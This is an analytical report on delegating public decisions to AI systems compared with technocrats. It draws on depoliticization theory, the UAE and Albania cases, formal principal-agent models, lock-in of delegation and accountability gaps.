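# Delegating public decisions to AI and to technocrats: where the comparison fails

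## What is being compared

In the study of government, delegation means handing a decision to someone else while intending to keep control of it. The person or body that hands over the decision is the principal, and the one that receives it is the delegate. A representative democracy is largely a chain of delegations. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature keeps a minister in office, the minister directs an agency, and an official in the agency decides whether a particular person gets a pension, a permit or a fine. At least in principle, each principal can control its delegate. Voters can remove legislators, legislators can bring down a minister or cut a budget, ministers can appoint and instruct the heads of agencies, and agencies can dismiss their staff.

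Since the 1980s many democracies have loosened one of these links. They gave central banks control of interest rates and put regulators in charge of supervising markets, utilities and medicines, and they passed laws that protect the people in charge from dismissal or instruction by politicians. Political scientists call this protection "insulation", and they call unelected officials who hold power because of their expertise "technocrats". Governments have now begun to delegate public decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems as well. How well we can predict the results from some forty years of experience with technocrats depends on how similar AI systems are to them.

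An AI system usually enters the chain near the bottom, where it either helps an official or takes over the official's work. It often comes with a vendor, which supplies or runs the system and answers to the agency through a contract. The vendor's engineers may be able to change how the system behaves without holding any public office. Making a central bank independent generally takes an act of the legislature, with a public argument about the powers involved, whereas an agency can often acquire software through an ordinary purchase, without a vote on whether power has moved.

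### Elections that decide less

Moving decisions out of the reach of elected politicians and party competition is usually called depoliticization. In *Post-Democracy* (2004), the British sociologist Colin Crouch argued that elections still change governments, but that campaigns have become managed spectacles while governments settle matters of substance in private with business. In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair focused on parties, describing how their membership shrank, turnout fell, party leaders retreated into state institutions, and decisions moved to bodies that voters cannot remove. His main example of such a body was the European Union.

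Peter Burnham, writing about Tony Blair's government in 2001, described a more deliberate process. He argued that ministers distance themselves from the politics of a decision so that others take the blame, often while keeping a good deal of indirect control. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller (2006) then sorted the tactics into three types. A government can create a body with a technical mandate, bind itself to a rule such as an exchange-rate target, or persuade the public that no real choice exists.

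All of them hold that elections continue but decide less. They differ on where the power goes, which matters for any forecast. If Mair is right, voters will struggle to recover the control they lose, whereas if Burnham is right, part of the loss is for show and a minister who wants the decision back may be able to take it. None of these works is about AI, but using a computer to apply a benefits formula to every claimant is close to a pure case of binding oneself to a rule.

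The analogy between AI systems and technocrats is attractive for three reasons. In both cases, the principal has less information than the delegate. A finance minister cannot easily check a central bank's inflation forecast, and a caseworker cannot easily check a model that weighs hundreds of variables. Politicians can also shift blame to either one. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats a joke from the Western Balkans that the answer to unpopular decisions is to "blame the bot". Finally, both are promoted as protection from the principal's own weaknesses. Economists recommended independent central banks because politicians facing an election are tempted to let inflation rise, and the case for AI in public purchasing is often that officials are tempted to take bribes.

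### The people inside the state

Technocrats, however, are people, and one recent argument depends on that fact. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve human interests as well as they do partly because citizens vote, but more because states depend on people. States need citizens to pay taxes, work, serve as soldiers and obey most laws without force, and they need people to staff every level of government. Officials apply the law with discretion and judgment, and members of the security forces can question or refuse orders. This dependence keeps institutions "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values", in autocracies as well as democracies.

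On this argument, if AI systems take over those jobs, the tether weakens even if every election happens on schedule. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI in these roles anyway, because rival states are doing so, it is cheaper, and an AI system under effective control does not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

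The evidence for this is uneven. The paper's best historical example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so needs its citizens' consent less. That example supports the point about taxpayers much more strongly than the point about staff. The paper acknowledges that people also staffed the worst governments in history. It claims that human staff set an outer limit on what a state can do, not that they guarantee decency.

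Even so, the argument exposes a gap in the analogy. Moving control of interest rates from a finance ministry to a central bank left the state with as many people as before, so the record of depoliticization is not direct evidence of what happens when the state no longer depends on people. An AI system's obedience may also make it easier for a minister to control than a stubborn regulator, but citizens lose an official who might have refused to carry out the minister's order.

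### Kinds of system and degrees of delegation

"AI" covers systems that differ considerably in how they make delegated decisions. The simplest follow fixed rules. Programmers translate a law or formula into code, the same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone with access to the code can find the line that produced it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, worked this way.

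A scoring model is trained on past cases to find the weights that best predict some outcome, such as whether a claim turned out to be wrong. It then uses those weights to score each new case. Officials choose the score that triggers action on a claim, but nobody chooses the individual weights. The Dutch tax authority used such a model in what became the childcare benefits scandal.

General-purpose AI agents are the newest of these machines. An agent is software built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, and uses other software to carry them out. The steps might include searching a register, writing a letter or approving a payment. A public agency can give an agent tasks its developers did not anticipate, which makes it more like a human official than the other machines are, and harder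 to check in advance.

Governments also differ in how much of a decision they hand over. A system may advise an official who decides, propose a decision that takes effect once an official signs it off, or decide alone. These arrangements are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, because an official with two minutes for each case may sign whatever appears on the screen. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". Where this bias is strong, the system is in effect deciding alone, even if an official must sign off.

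### The United Arab Emirates: half of government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology. They therefore have a reason to be generous when counting the sectors and services that have moved.

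The systems launched so far are more modest than the announcement. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes the first four agents, which the government presented in May, mostly as help for staff. One supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, and one gives customer-service workers faster access to information. Only the fourth, which manages IT services and assists technicians, sounds as if it might do much on its own. WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that officials began planning in August for agents in policy work, under the principle "human leads, AI enables".

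The Cabinet AI Advisor, introduced in September, is at the other end of the chain. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, connect them to past cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The recommendations are formally advice, but this arrangement is very close to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which politicians still make the decisions but AI supplies most of the analysis.

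When the cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, the target had become a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). "Supported by" is easier to achieve than "autonomous", though one phrase in an English-language release can't support much of a conclusion. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at Reem Finance, had said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

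Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, said that about 30 per cent of services carry too much risk for AI and that any agent's decision affecting a person's livelihood is "a red line". Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* also quotes him as saying that every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm. Mira, an AI assistant for the public due in March 2027, will test the red line because it will focus at first on work permits and passports, along with health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A work permit directly affects a person's livelihood, so if the red line and the plan for Mira both hold, a person must still make any decision to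 refuse one.

Vendors take part through FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies build and run their agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported on 27 November that 17 companies had joined the platform. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them.

So far the official record consists of launches, targets and training plans. The number of decisions that AI agents make without a person would be more informative. The UAE is a federation of monarchies whose cabinet does not depend on an elected parliament, so its chain of delegation starts with rulers. The plan can therefore show how far AI can spread through an administration, but little about whether elections come to decide less.

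### Albania: a minister without a ministry's work

Albania went further by giving an AI system the title of minister. On 11 September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled Diella, a digital figure of a woman in traditional costume, as state minister for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement (EU Institute for Security Studies, 2025). Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had started as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the country's portal for public services.

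A week later, screens in parliament showed the virtual minister giving a speech in a synthetic voice while opposition members shouted and banged on their desks. The session lasted 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025). According to the German broadcaster DW, Rama himself is directly responsible for the virtual minister, so the relevant link in the chain is still a human being.

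The work behind the title has moved slowly. NOA's *Prokurimi publik me inteligjencë artificiale, objektiv për vitin 2027* (2026) reports a March 2026 speech in which Rama set a target of completing AI-based procurement by 2027. By May local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and construction was about to start. In November Rama was still announcing that work on the new system was beginning. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says the planned uses are analysing risk and preparing documents, with Diella managing a virtual file on each business. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second AI system, Gjoni, is to join "soon", and that Rama now stresses that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. 24 ore's *95% e shërbimeve online, synojmë një proces prokurimi tërësisht përmes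 inteligjencës artificiale* reports that he has called procurement run entirely by AI a dream of his, and a complicated one.

Meanwhile, the older kind of delegation, to human specialists, has gone ahead. Rama said in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* that ministries and ministers no longer handle tenders, because a specialised central purchasing body has taken over that work and other tenders are moving to it step by step. Flinders and Buller would recognise this as depoliticization, carried out by people with an AI figure, Diella, as its public face. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which relays the findings of the journalists' network OCCRP. The investigation does not prove guilt, but even software that cannot take a bribe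 depends on developers and administrators who can.

### Replacing the delegate and ending the delegation

Several things constrain human experts, and an AI system seems to lack most of them. A regulator wants to look competent to people who may promote or hire her. Economists call this motive career concerns and have modelled it formally. She also belongs to a profession with norms, can be made to explain herself in person, can lose her job, and can handle only a limited number of cases a day. An AI system has no career to protect and no comparable limit on its caseload. One system can decide every case in a country, so a single flaw can produce the same mistake everywhere at once.

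Some of the differences favour the AI system. An agency can test it on thousands of old cases before giving it any authority, which no appointments board can do with a candidate, and can log every step the system takes. The vendor may also have some of the motives the system lacks, since it has a reputation to protect and wants its contract renewed. How much each difference matters in practice is an empirical question.

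Dismissal can mean replacing the delegate or ending the delegation. A government replaces the delegate when it puts another official, body or AI system in the same role, for example by appointing a new central bank governor or switching to a rival company's model. It ends the delegation when it returns the decision to elected politicians or to officials they direct. A government can do either with a central bank, and if it repeals the bank's independence, it still has economists who know how to set an interest rate. An AI system may be far easier to replace than a governor with a fixed term, but the delegation may be harder to end if the officials who once did the work have left and nobody has trained successors. Lock-in occurs when the principal could legally end the delegation but is unwilling to accept the expense or disruption of doing so.

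The UAE's plans show how a government could keep replacing AI systems without ever returning a decision to a person. FedAI includes a gateway to several commercial and open-source models, which should make it easier to replace one vendor's model with another's, but it doesn't help return decisions to people. The plan to train 80,000 federal employees in AI might help with that if the training keeps them able to do the work themselves, but might not if it teaches them only to supervise agents.

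## What theory says about motives and about taking power back

Economists have modelled career concerns precisely enough for us to work out what changes when an AI system replaces an official. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini asked whether a society does better to give a policy task to an elected politician or to an independent official, such as a central bank governor. In their model, both dislike effort and work only as hard as it serves their own interests. They differ in who judges them and how.

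### The model, step by step

The result of a policy, y, depends on ability and effort:

y = θ + a

Here θ is the policymaker's ability and a is effort. Ability is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean θ̄ and standard deviation σ, so a large σ means that policymakers differ widely in ability. The policymaker chooses how hard to work before learning θ. Afterwards everyone sees y (low inflation, for example), but nobody can tell how much of it came from ability and how much from effort.

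Effort has a cost, C(a), and the cost of a little more effort, C′(a), rises the harder a policymaker already works. The policymaker therefore adds effort until C′(a) equals the reward for that extra effort. A contract that paid according to y would produce the ideal amount of effort. Alesina and Tabellini rule out such contracts because public policies usually have many goals that are hard to measure, so the rewards in their model are reputation and elections.

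An official's reward is the talent that outsiders, such as future employers, see in her. They expect some level of effort, aᵉ, subtract it from the result and credit the rest to ability. Their estimate is therefore y − aᵉ, which equals θ + a − aᵉ, and one more unit of effort makes her look one unit more able. If a unit of perceived ability is worth α to her, she works until α = C′(a). With α set to 1, this becomes

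1 = C′(a)

The extra effort doesn't mislead employers on average, because they guess it correctly and subtract it when judging an official's talent. But she keeps working because she would look less talented than she is if she slacked.

A politician wants re-election. Voters keep him if y is at least as good as they would expect from a replacement of average ability, and any effort beyond that threshold earns him nothing. What matters to him is how much a little more effort raises his chance of reaching it, and this depends on the height of the bell curve at its centre. If office is worth 1 to him, he works until

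1/(σ√(2π)) = C′(a)

The paper leaves the cost of effort general. If, for example, C(a) = a²/2, then C′(a) = a, and the official exerts effort of 1 whatever σ is. The politician exerts about 0.40 if σ = 1 and about 1.99 if σ = 0.2. The politician works harder when σ is small because a little effort can swing an election between politicians of similar talent, whereas talent mostly decides the result when they differ widely.

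An effort of 1.99 would cost the politician about 1.98, almost twice what office is worth to him, so with these numbers he would do better to make no effort and lose. The comparison still holds if the cost of effort is higher. With C(a) = 5a²/2 and σ = 0.2, the official exerts an effort of 0.2 and the politician about 0.40, which he prefers to giving up.

Results also depend on luck. Alesina and Tabellini add a random term with its own standard deviation, σₑ, and outsiders discount a good result because luck may explain it. The official now works until β = C′(a), where β = σ²/(σ² + σₑ²) is the share of the variation in results that comes from ability. With the simpler cost function, if ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1, the official's effort falls from 1 to 0.5 and the politician's from 0.40 to 0.28, so poor monitoring reduces effort in both cases. If the standard deviation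 of ability doubles to 2, the official's effort rises to 0.8, because results now reveal more about her ability, while the politician's falls to 0.18.

### Which tasks to delegate, and which ones politicians give away

Alesina and Tabellini therefore advise giving officials the tasks for which talent matters more than effort, and those for which it is hard to know in advance who has the talent. Monetary policy, regulation and managing public debt seem to fit. The argument requires only that officials have a stronger incentive than politicians to appear talented, not that they be more talented.

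A longer working-paper version, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004), also considers what happens when the public changes its mind. Voters must write an official's mandate before they know which of two goals they will care about. The official then puts all her effort into the goal in the mandate, even if the public has come to prefer the other one, whereas a politician follows the voters. This may be why governments delegate monetary policy, where most people agree on the goal, and keep control of foreign policy, where views can change quickly. One remedy is to let politicians set the goal and officials choose the means, as in the United Kingdom, where the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it.

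A rigid mandate can also be an advantage. Economists call a policy time inconsistent when the choice that looks best in advance stops looking best once people have acted on it. For instance, a government may promise low inflation but be tempted to let prices rise faster once employers and workers have settled wages, because surprise inflation can temporarily reduce unemployment. An official whose only task is to control inflation has no reason to give in to that temptation.

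To explain redistribution, Alesina and Tabellini imagine three voters sharing a cake. A politician needs only two of their votes, so he gives those two voters half the cake each and the third nothing, which lets him win with less effort. An official gains nothing from favouring anyone, because outsiders judge her on the size of the whole cake. Voters who don't know whether they will be in the majority should therefore prefer an official, provided that someone can instruct her to be fair and trust her to obey. If her choices would be arbitrary, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who at least has to look after a majority. The paper's evidence on this point is thin. It cites a comparison of two Indian commissions that distribute money to the states, in which the non-political one kept closer to the stated aims of equity.

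Politicians usually decide what to delegate, however, and their interests differ from the public's. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) predict that politicians will keep redistributive tasks, because these help them build winning coalitions. Politicians will also tend to keep tasks that bring in campaign contributions and hand over those that are mostly hard work.

In the model, politicians always keep the redistributive task, but they only tend to hand off the risky one. Voters who dislike uncertainty favor an incumbent somewhat because he is familiar, and he keeps more of that advantage if the results of his work show his ability clearly. This gives him a reason to pass a task that depends heavily on luck to an official, who can also take the blame if it goes badly. But voters can then expect more of him on the safe task he keeps, so he has to work harder.

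The Robodebt and Dutch childcare systems probably fit the prediction about redistribution, even though both dealt with benefits and deciding who gets a benefit is redistributive. Politicians still decided which groups should receive money and how much, which is the part that wins votes. The systems applied those choices, or looked for errors, one person at a time. A wrong decision about a single claimant rarely breaks up a coalition, and a minister can blame the system for an unpopular wave of decisions.

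### Officials who care about the decision itself

Alesina and Tabellini leave out officials who want to do the job well for its own sake. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), build their model around such a motive. Their official likes being in office, but she also wants a legacy, which means personally making the decision she believes in. With probability π she is "congruent", meaning she wants what a fully informed public would want. Otherwise she wants the opposite, and the public can't tell in advance which type she is.

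Maskin and Tirole model an official who chooses between a popular and an unpopular action in each of two periods. The popular action is right with probability p, and the official knows whether it is. An elected official who cares more about office than about her legacy will choose the popular action whether or not it is right, which they call pandering. An unelected official, whom they call a "judge", has no reason to pander and follows her own preference. They say that most of the argument also applies to appointed bureaucrats whose tenure hardly depends on what they do.

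If p = 0.6 and π = 0.7, the public gets an expected 1.2 out of two decisions right when it decides directly, and a judge gets 1.4. A politician who panders gets 1.3, because she follows the public in the first period and her own preference in the second. A politician who cares more about her legacy gets about 1.44, slightly more than the judge, because voters can replace her if her first decision suggests that she does not share their aims.

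The case for judges gets stronger when finding out which action is right takes work. A judge can act on what she learns, while a politician who learns that the popular action is wrong may lose her job if she acts on that knowledge. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make highly technical decisions. They also argue that these officials should have narrower discretion than politicians, because only a politician's choices help voters decide whom to remove.

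Nobody can reward a judge for her aims or vote her out over them, so the quality of her decisions depends almost entirely on π, the probability that she shared the public's aims when she was appointed.

### An AI system in the official's place

None of these papers is about machines, so what follows extends the models beyond anything their authors claim.

An AI system has no career, so α, the value of a reputation for talent, is zero. A human official in that position would do nothing, because work would be a burden to her and bring no reward. That result doesn't apply to an AI system, because it doesn't weigh work against leisure, and the agency or the vendor pays for the electricity and computing time it uses. A scoring model applies the same weights to its ten-thousandth file as to its first. Since the system finds effort neither rewarding nor burdensome, the equation for effort no longer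 determines how much it makes.

The important question is then whether the delegate pursues what the public wants, which Maskin and Tirole ask about judges. For an AI system, the answer depends on the rules its programmers wrote or on the data and objective its developers used in training. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model to find claims that past investigators marked as overpaid. The model may become very good at this. The public presumably also wants the agency to find people it has underpaid, but the training objective didn't include that, and more computing power won't add it. Similarly, in the 2004 paper, an official puts all her effort into the task in her mandate and none into the other.

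In some respects this makes an AI system easier to manage. Maskin and Tirole treat π partly as a measure of how well the public can screen its officials. Testing a system on old cases is a form of screening, so it should raise π, but only for cases that resemble the old ones and only if the agency knows which old decisions were correct.

Having one AI system decide every case carries a greater risk of widespread error than dividing the cases among many officials. Maskin and Tirole show that, if changing officials has no drawbacks, a cautious public should prefer two officials who serve one period each to one who serves both. With π = 0.7, a single official gets both decisions right 70 per cent of the time and both wrong 30 per cent of the time. Two independently chosen officials get both wrong only 9 per cent of the time, and the average number of right decisions is 1.4 either way. One AI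 system that decides every case is like the single official in this example, and lacks the protection that 1,000 separately chosen caseworkers would provide. The difference is smaller in practice, because caseworkers share training and instructions and so make some of the same mistakes.

AI systems are also worse than technocrats at holding a government to its commitments. A central banker's mandate solves time inconsistency only because ministers can't easily change it. A minister may be able to change an AI system by asking the vendor for an update. This is useful when the public's preferences change, but people have little reason to trust a promise that a minister can quietly revise. An AI system could serve as a commitment only if the law protected its settings roughly as it protects a central bank governor.

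A government may lose little when AI removes the career motive, because AI systems mostly enter government near the bottom. Alesina and Tabellini limit their model to people at the top, and they note that job security and promotion by seniority may make a reputation for talent much less important lower down. A caseworker with a permanent post may never have had much career incentive. Perhaps a supervisor, the norms of her profession or concern for her clients kept her careful. The last two are closer to Maskin and Tirole's legacy motive than to career concerns. The career argument applies more strongly to something like the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, which does work that senior officials would otherwise do with their reputations at stake.

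### How much of the incentive the vendor restores

The same models give a rough idea of how far the vendor's concern for its reputation and for renewal makes up for the system's lack of a career. A vendor that sells to many governments resembles the official, because every result affects what future customers think of it. A vendor that cares about one large contract is more like the politician, because the agency either renews or doesn't, and the vendor gains little by doing much better than renewal requires.

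That second vendor works harder when the agency can leave more easily. Suppose the contract is worth 1 to the vendor, effort a costs it a²/2 and σ = 1. If the agency can switch to an average rival at no cost, the vendor's effort is 0.40, the same as the politician's. If switching costs the agency the equivalent of one unit of quality, it will keep a vendor up to one unit worse than the rival, so renewal is about 84 per cent likely and effort falls to 0.24. If switching costs two units, renewal is about 98 per cent likely and effort falls to 0.05. The numbers are hypothetical, but Alesina and Tabellini describe the same mechanism for politicians who secure their seats through redistribution and so have less reason to exert effort.

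The vendor's incentives also depend on what the agency measures. At renewal, the agency will probably look at speed, cost and how often the system broke down. None of those figures would include a person whose claim the system wrongly refused and who never appealed. The vendor therefore has a much stronger reason to fix failures the agency notices than to look for failures only claimants notice. A human official's future employers may miss such cases too, but the official might have met some of the claimants herself.

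Renewal can restore a fair amount of the missing incentive when rivals exist, switching is easy and the agency measures what the public cares about. If any of these conditions fails badly, renewal restores much less.

### How well principal-agent theory fits

Political scientists usually study delegation with principal-agent theory, a more general framework that covers any case in which a principal can't fully observe or control a delegate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply it to AI by going through six assumptions from a 2005 review by the political scientist Gary Miller. They argue that all six apply. The right-hand column below gives this report's own judgments of fit, which are less favourable.

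| Assumption | How Wuttke and colleagues apply it to AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate's actions affect the principal | Systems review tax returns, process immigration applications and flag possible fraud | Strong |
| The principal can't observe those actions directly | Even trained administrators struggle to interpret complex models | Partial, since logs can show what a system did but often not why |
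| The delegate is self-interested | Biased data or a poorly defined objective can pull results away from the principal's goals | Weak |
| There is one unified principal | Policymakers and senior administrators decide whether and how to use AI | Weak |
| Both sides know the rules and the delegate is rational | The system optimises the objective its developers set | Weak in unfamiliar cases |
| The principal has the bargaining power | Vendors, standard products and existing infrastructure reduce it | Weak |

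Wuttke and colleagues argue that a technical flaw in an AI system can push results away from the principal's goals much as a selfish motive would, and they call the resulting gap "technically induced rather than motivational". They seem right about the results, but the two problems need different remedies. Closer supervision or a better reward will probably improve the work of an employee who shirks, but neither will fix a scoring model trained on biased data, so someone has to find the flaw and correct it. However, a scoring model does not behave better during an inspection, so a random sample of its decisions is a fairly reliable guide to the rest. Only tests can show whether a general-purpose agent is equally consistent.

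The assumption of a single principal obscures conflicts between the people and bodies a system is meant to serve. A minister may want to spend less, an agency may want shorter queues, and voters may want fair treatment, but the agency usually signs the contract. An AI system can do exactly what the agency asked for and still fail the voters. Under principal-agent theory, this would count as successful control if the agency were treated as the principal. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a human official might have objected in this situation.

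The theory assumes that delegates are rational because rational delegates are predictable. A finance minister who knows what a regulator is trying to achieve can work out roughly what the regulator will do. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to predict, because developers and public managers may understand a model's objective and still not know how the model will behave in a new situation.

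The standard theory fits bargaining power worst. It assumes that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but a small agency buying a standard product from a large vendor is closer to receiving one. Wuttke and colleagues concede much of this and add that a government finds it harder to renegotiate or revoke the arrangement once AI has replaced its human experts.

They group the resulting problems under assessability (whether the principal can judge the decisions), dependency (whether it can reverse the delegation) and contestability (whether anyone can challenge a decision). They worry about "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains lead a government to use AI more widely and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. Their survey experiment measured how citizens react to this prospect, so it can't show whether governments lose control. Answering that question requires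 a theory of how delegations become hard to end.

### Why taking a decision back can get harder

Alesina and Tabellini's work is not much help here. In their 2005 paper, they assume that politicians can change who does what after any election, because ordinary legislation can change bureaucratic institutions. This is a reasonable description of the law, but it leaves out what happens to people and skills while a delegation lasts.

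The political scientist Paul Pierson offered a more useful account in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A process is path dependent when each step makes it harder to change course, even if another course would have been better at the outset. Drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, Pierson attributed this effect to large set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's tendency to back the option they expect to win.

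Each of these could affect a benefits agency that adopts AI. The agency pays to connect the system to its registers and would have to pay again to build something else. Staff learn to work around the system's quirks. Other agencies design their own forms and databases to match its output. Students who might have become caseworkers see that nobody is hiring and train for other jobs. Pierson also argued that politics corrects such things more slowly than markets do, partly because politicians have short time horizons. A minister who ends the delegation faces the difficulties now, and the benefits may arrive only after the next election.

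Human agencies are also path dependent, so this argument alone does not make AI special. Neither does the competence-control dilemma, which Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel and two colleagues set out in 2020. A principal wants a competent delegate, but a delegate who knows far more than the principal is difficult to monitor or overrule. If the principal tightens its control, it may lose some of that competence. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, treats the dilemma as inherent in governing through intermediaries and notes that the EU's member states rely on many intermediaries to regulate the common market.

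The gap in competence may widen differently when a government delegates decisions to AI. A regulator's staff gradually come to know more than the ministry does, but the ministry could later hire them. An AI system may also improve over time, and meanwhile the agency using it can lose the people who used to do the work. The agency then has nobody who can take the decisions back and few people who can tell whether the system is making them well.

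A government can have good reason to leave a decision with a more competent delegate. If an AI system decides cases better than people ever did, ending the delegation means accepting worse decisions. Lock-in is a more serious problem when a government would prefer to have people decide but can't afford to bring them back.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A hypothetical office has 1,000 caseworkers when it hands their decisions to an AI system. It dismisses nobody and gives them other duties, but each year 10 per cent of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the office doesn't replace them.

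| Years after the handover | Caseworkers left | Recruits needed to return to 1,000 | Recruits per remaining caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 590 | 410 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 349 | 651 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 206 | 794 | 3.9 |

Half the staff have left in less than seven years. Between the fifth year and the tenth, the number of recruits the office would need rises by 59 per cent, but the number each remaining caseworker would have to train grows to more than two and a half times what it was. The trainers would also be out of practice, having decided no cases for a decade.

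These numbers depend on their assumptions. The office might need fewer than 1,000 people if software still prepared the files, and some former caseworkers might come back if the salary were high enough. The office could also slow the decline considerably by replacing some of those who leave and having the new hires decide a sample of cases by hand. But that costs money every year and helps only if a government later wants the decisions back, so an agency under pressure to save money is likely to cut it early.

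Replacing the AI system might cost about the same in the tenth year as in the second. If the office owns its case records, has written down what the system must do and keeps a good set of test cases, a new vendor can compete on much the same terms as the old one. Replacement becomes expensive if the vendor holds the records or has built connections that nobody documented. Although a vendor contract can't bring back the caseworkers, the office can use it to prevent these problems.

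When an AI system is cheap to replace, the vendor keeps working because the agency can credibly threaten to leave. But a dissatisfied minister can also easily buy another AI system. If the minister does that and hiring stays frozen, more caseworkers leave, and the next minister who wants people to make the decisions will have to pay more for it.

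## Legal and ethical analysis of who answers and who can be dismissed

The power to replace a delegate is only one part of accountability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to, such as a parliament, a court or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to test the complaint that the European Union lacks accountability, but these three steps also work for automated decisions. The table applies them to a central banker and to those involved when a benefits agency uses AI to decide claims.

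| | Explains and justifies | Answers questions and receives judgement | Faces consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banker | Gives her own reasons in speeches and reports | Legislators question her in person | Her reputation suffers, but the law limits dismissal |
| AI system | Supplies logs, and sometimes text that reads like reasons | Staff can test it, but nobody can hold it to an answer | None that it would mind |
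| Official who signs | Can explain her own check, often not the system's output | Managers and tribunals can question her | Discipline or dismissal |
| Minister | Can explain why the government adopted the system | Parliament and the press can question him | Resignation or electoral defeat |
| Vendor | Explains what the contract requires | The agency can question it, the claimant usually can't | Damages or a lost contract |

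The central banker does well on the first two steps and less well on the third, because the law deliberately stops politicians from punishing her for an unpopular interest rate. AI should therefore be compared with a delegate who is only partly accountable.

The larger change is that AI spreads the three steps across different people, each of whom can truthfully say that someone else is better placed to answer. A central banker votes on the interest rate, knows why she voted as she did and has a reputation to lose. In the benefits agency, the vendor's engineers probably know most about how the system works, but they answer to the agency, and only for what the contract covers. The official who signs the decision has to face the claimant but may know little beyond the score on her screen. The minister has to face parliament but may never have heard of the case.

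A parliamentary committee can press a governor who gives an evasive answer, and can remind her of that answer a year later. A general-purpose agent will also answer questions, but its answers bind nobody, and the next version may give different ones.

### Punishment without anyone to punish

When people suffer harm, they often want whoever caused it to suffer too. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that increasing use of robots could leave this desire without a proper target, because there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Earlier writers had mostly worried about liability gaps, in which nobody has to pay for the damage. Danaher thinks the retribution gap is much harder to close. This is plausible because a legislature can make a vendor compensate the victim even if the vendor wasn't at fault, but it can't make an innocent engineer deserve blame.

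Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a bureaucracy needs from its staff. Managers and courts control officials through rewards and penalties, which only work on someone with what Schmitz and Bryson call "responsiveness to penalty". People dislike losing status, income and freedom, and nobody can switch those aversions off. Developers can build an AI system that responds to a penalty, but an operator or an intruder can remove the response or delete the memory of the penalty. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, which is an advantage because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

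The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that people could censure a misbehaving digital agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these measures are ordinary cybersecurity and don't imply that the agent is responsible, just as we swat flies without holding them responsible.

Repair can serve some of the purposes of punishment, however. If an agency corrects a scoring model after a mistake, the correction applies to every later decision, whereas disciplining one caseworker may not make her colleagues more careful. But the agency can correct the model only after somebody notices the mistake. A caseworker who fears a reprimand has a reason to look for mistakes beforehand.

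The 2020 article *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* questions whether the desire for retribution deserves so much respect. It treats the intuitions behind the gap as deontological, meaning they concern what wrongdoers deserve whether or not punishing them does any good, and argues for distrusting them. If the argument succeeds, an unfilled retribution gap may disappoint people without wronging them. The gap would still matter politically, because people who want someone punished may settle for whoever is closest to the decision.

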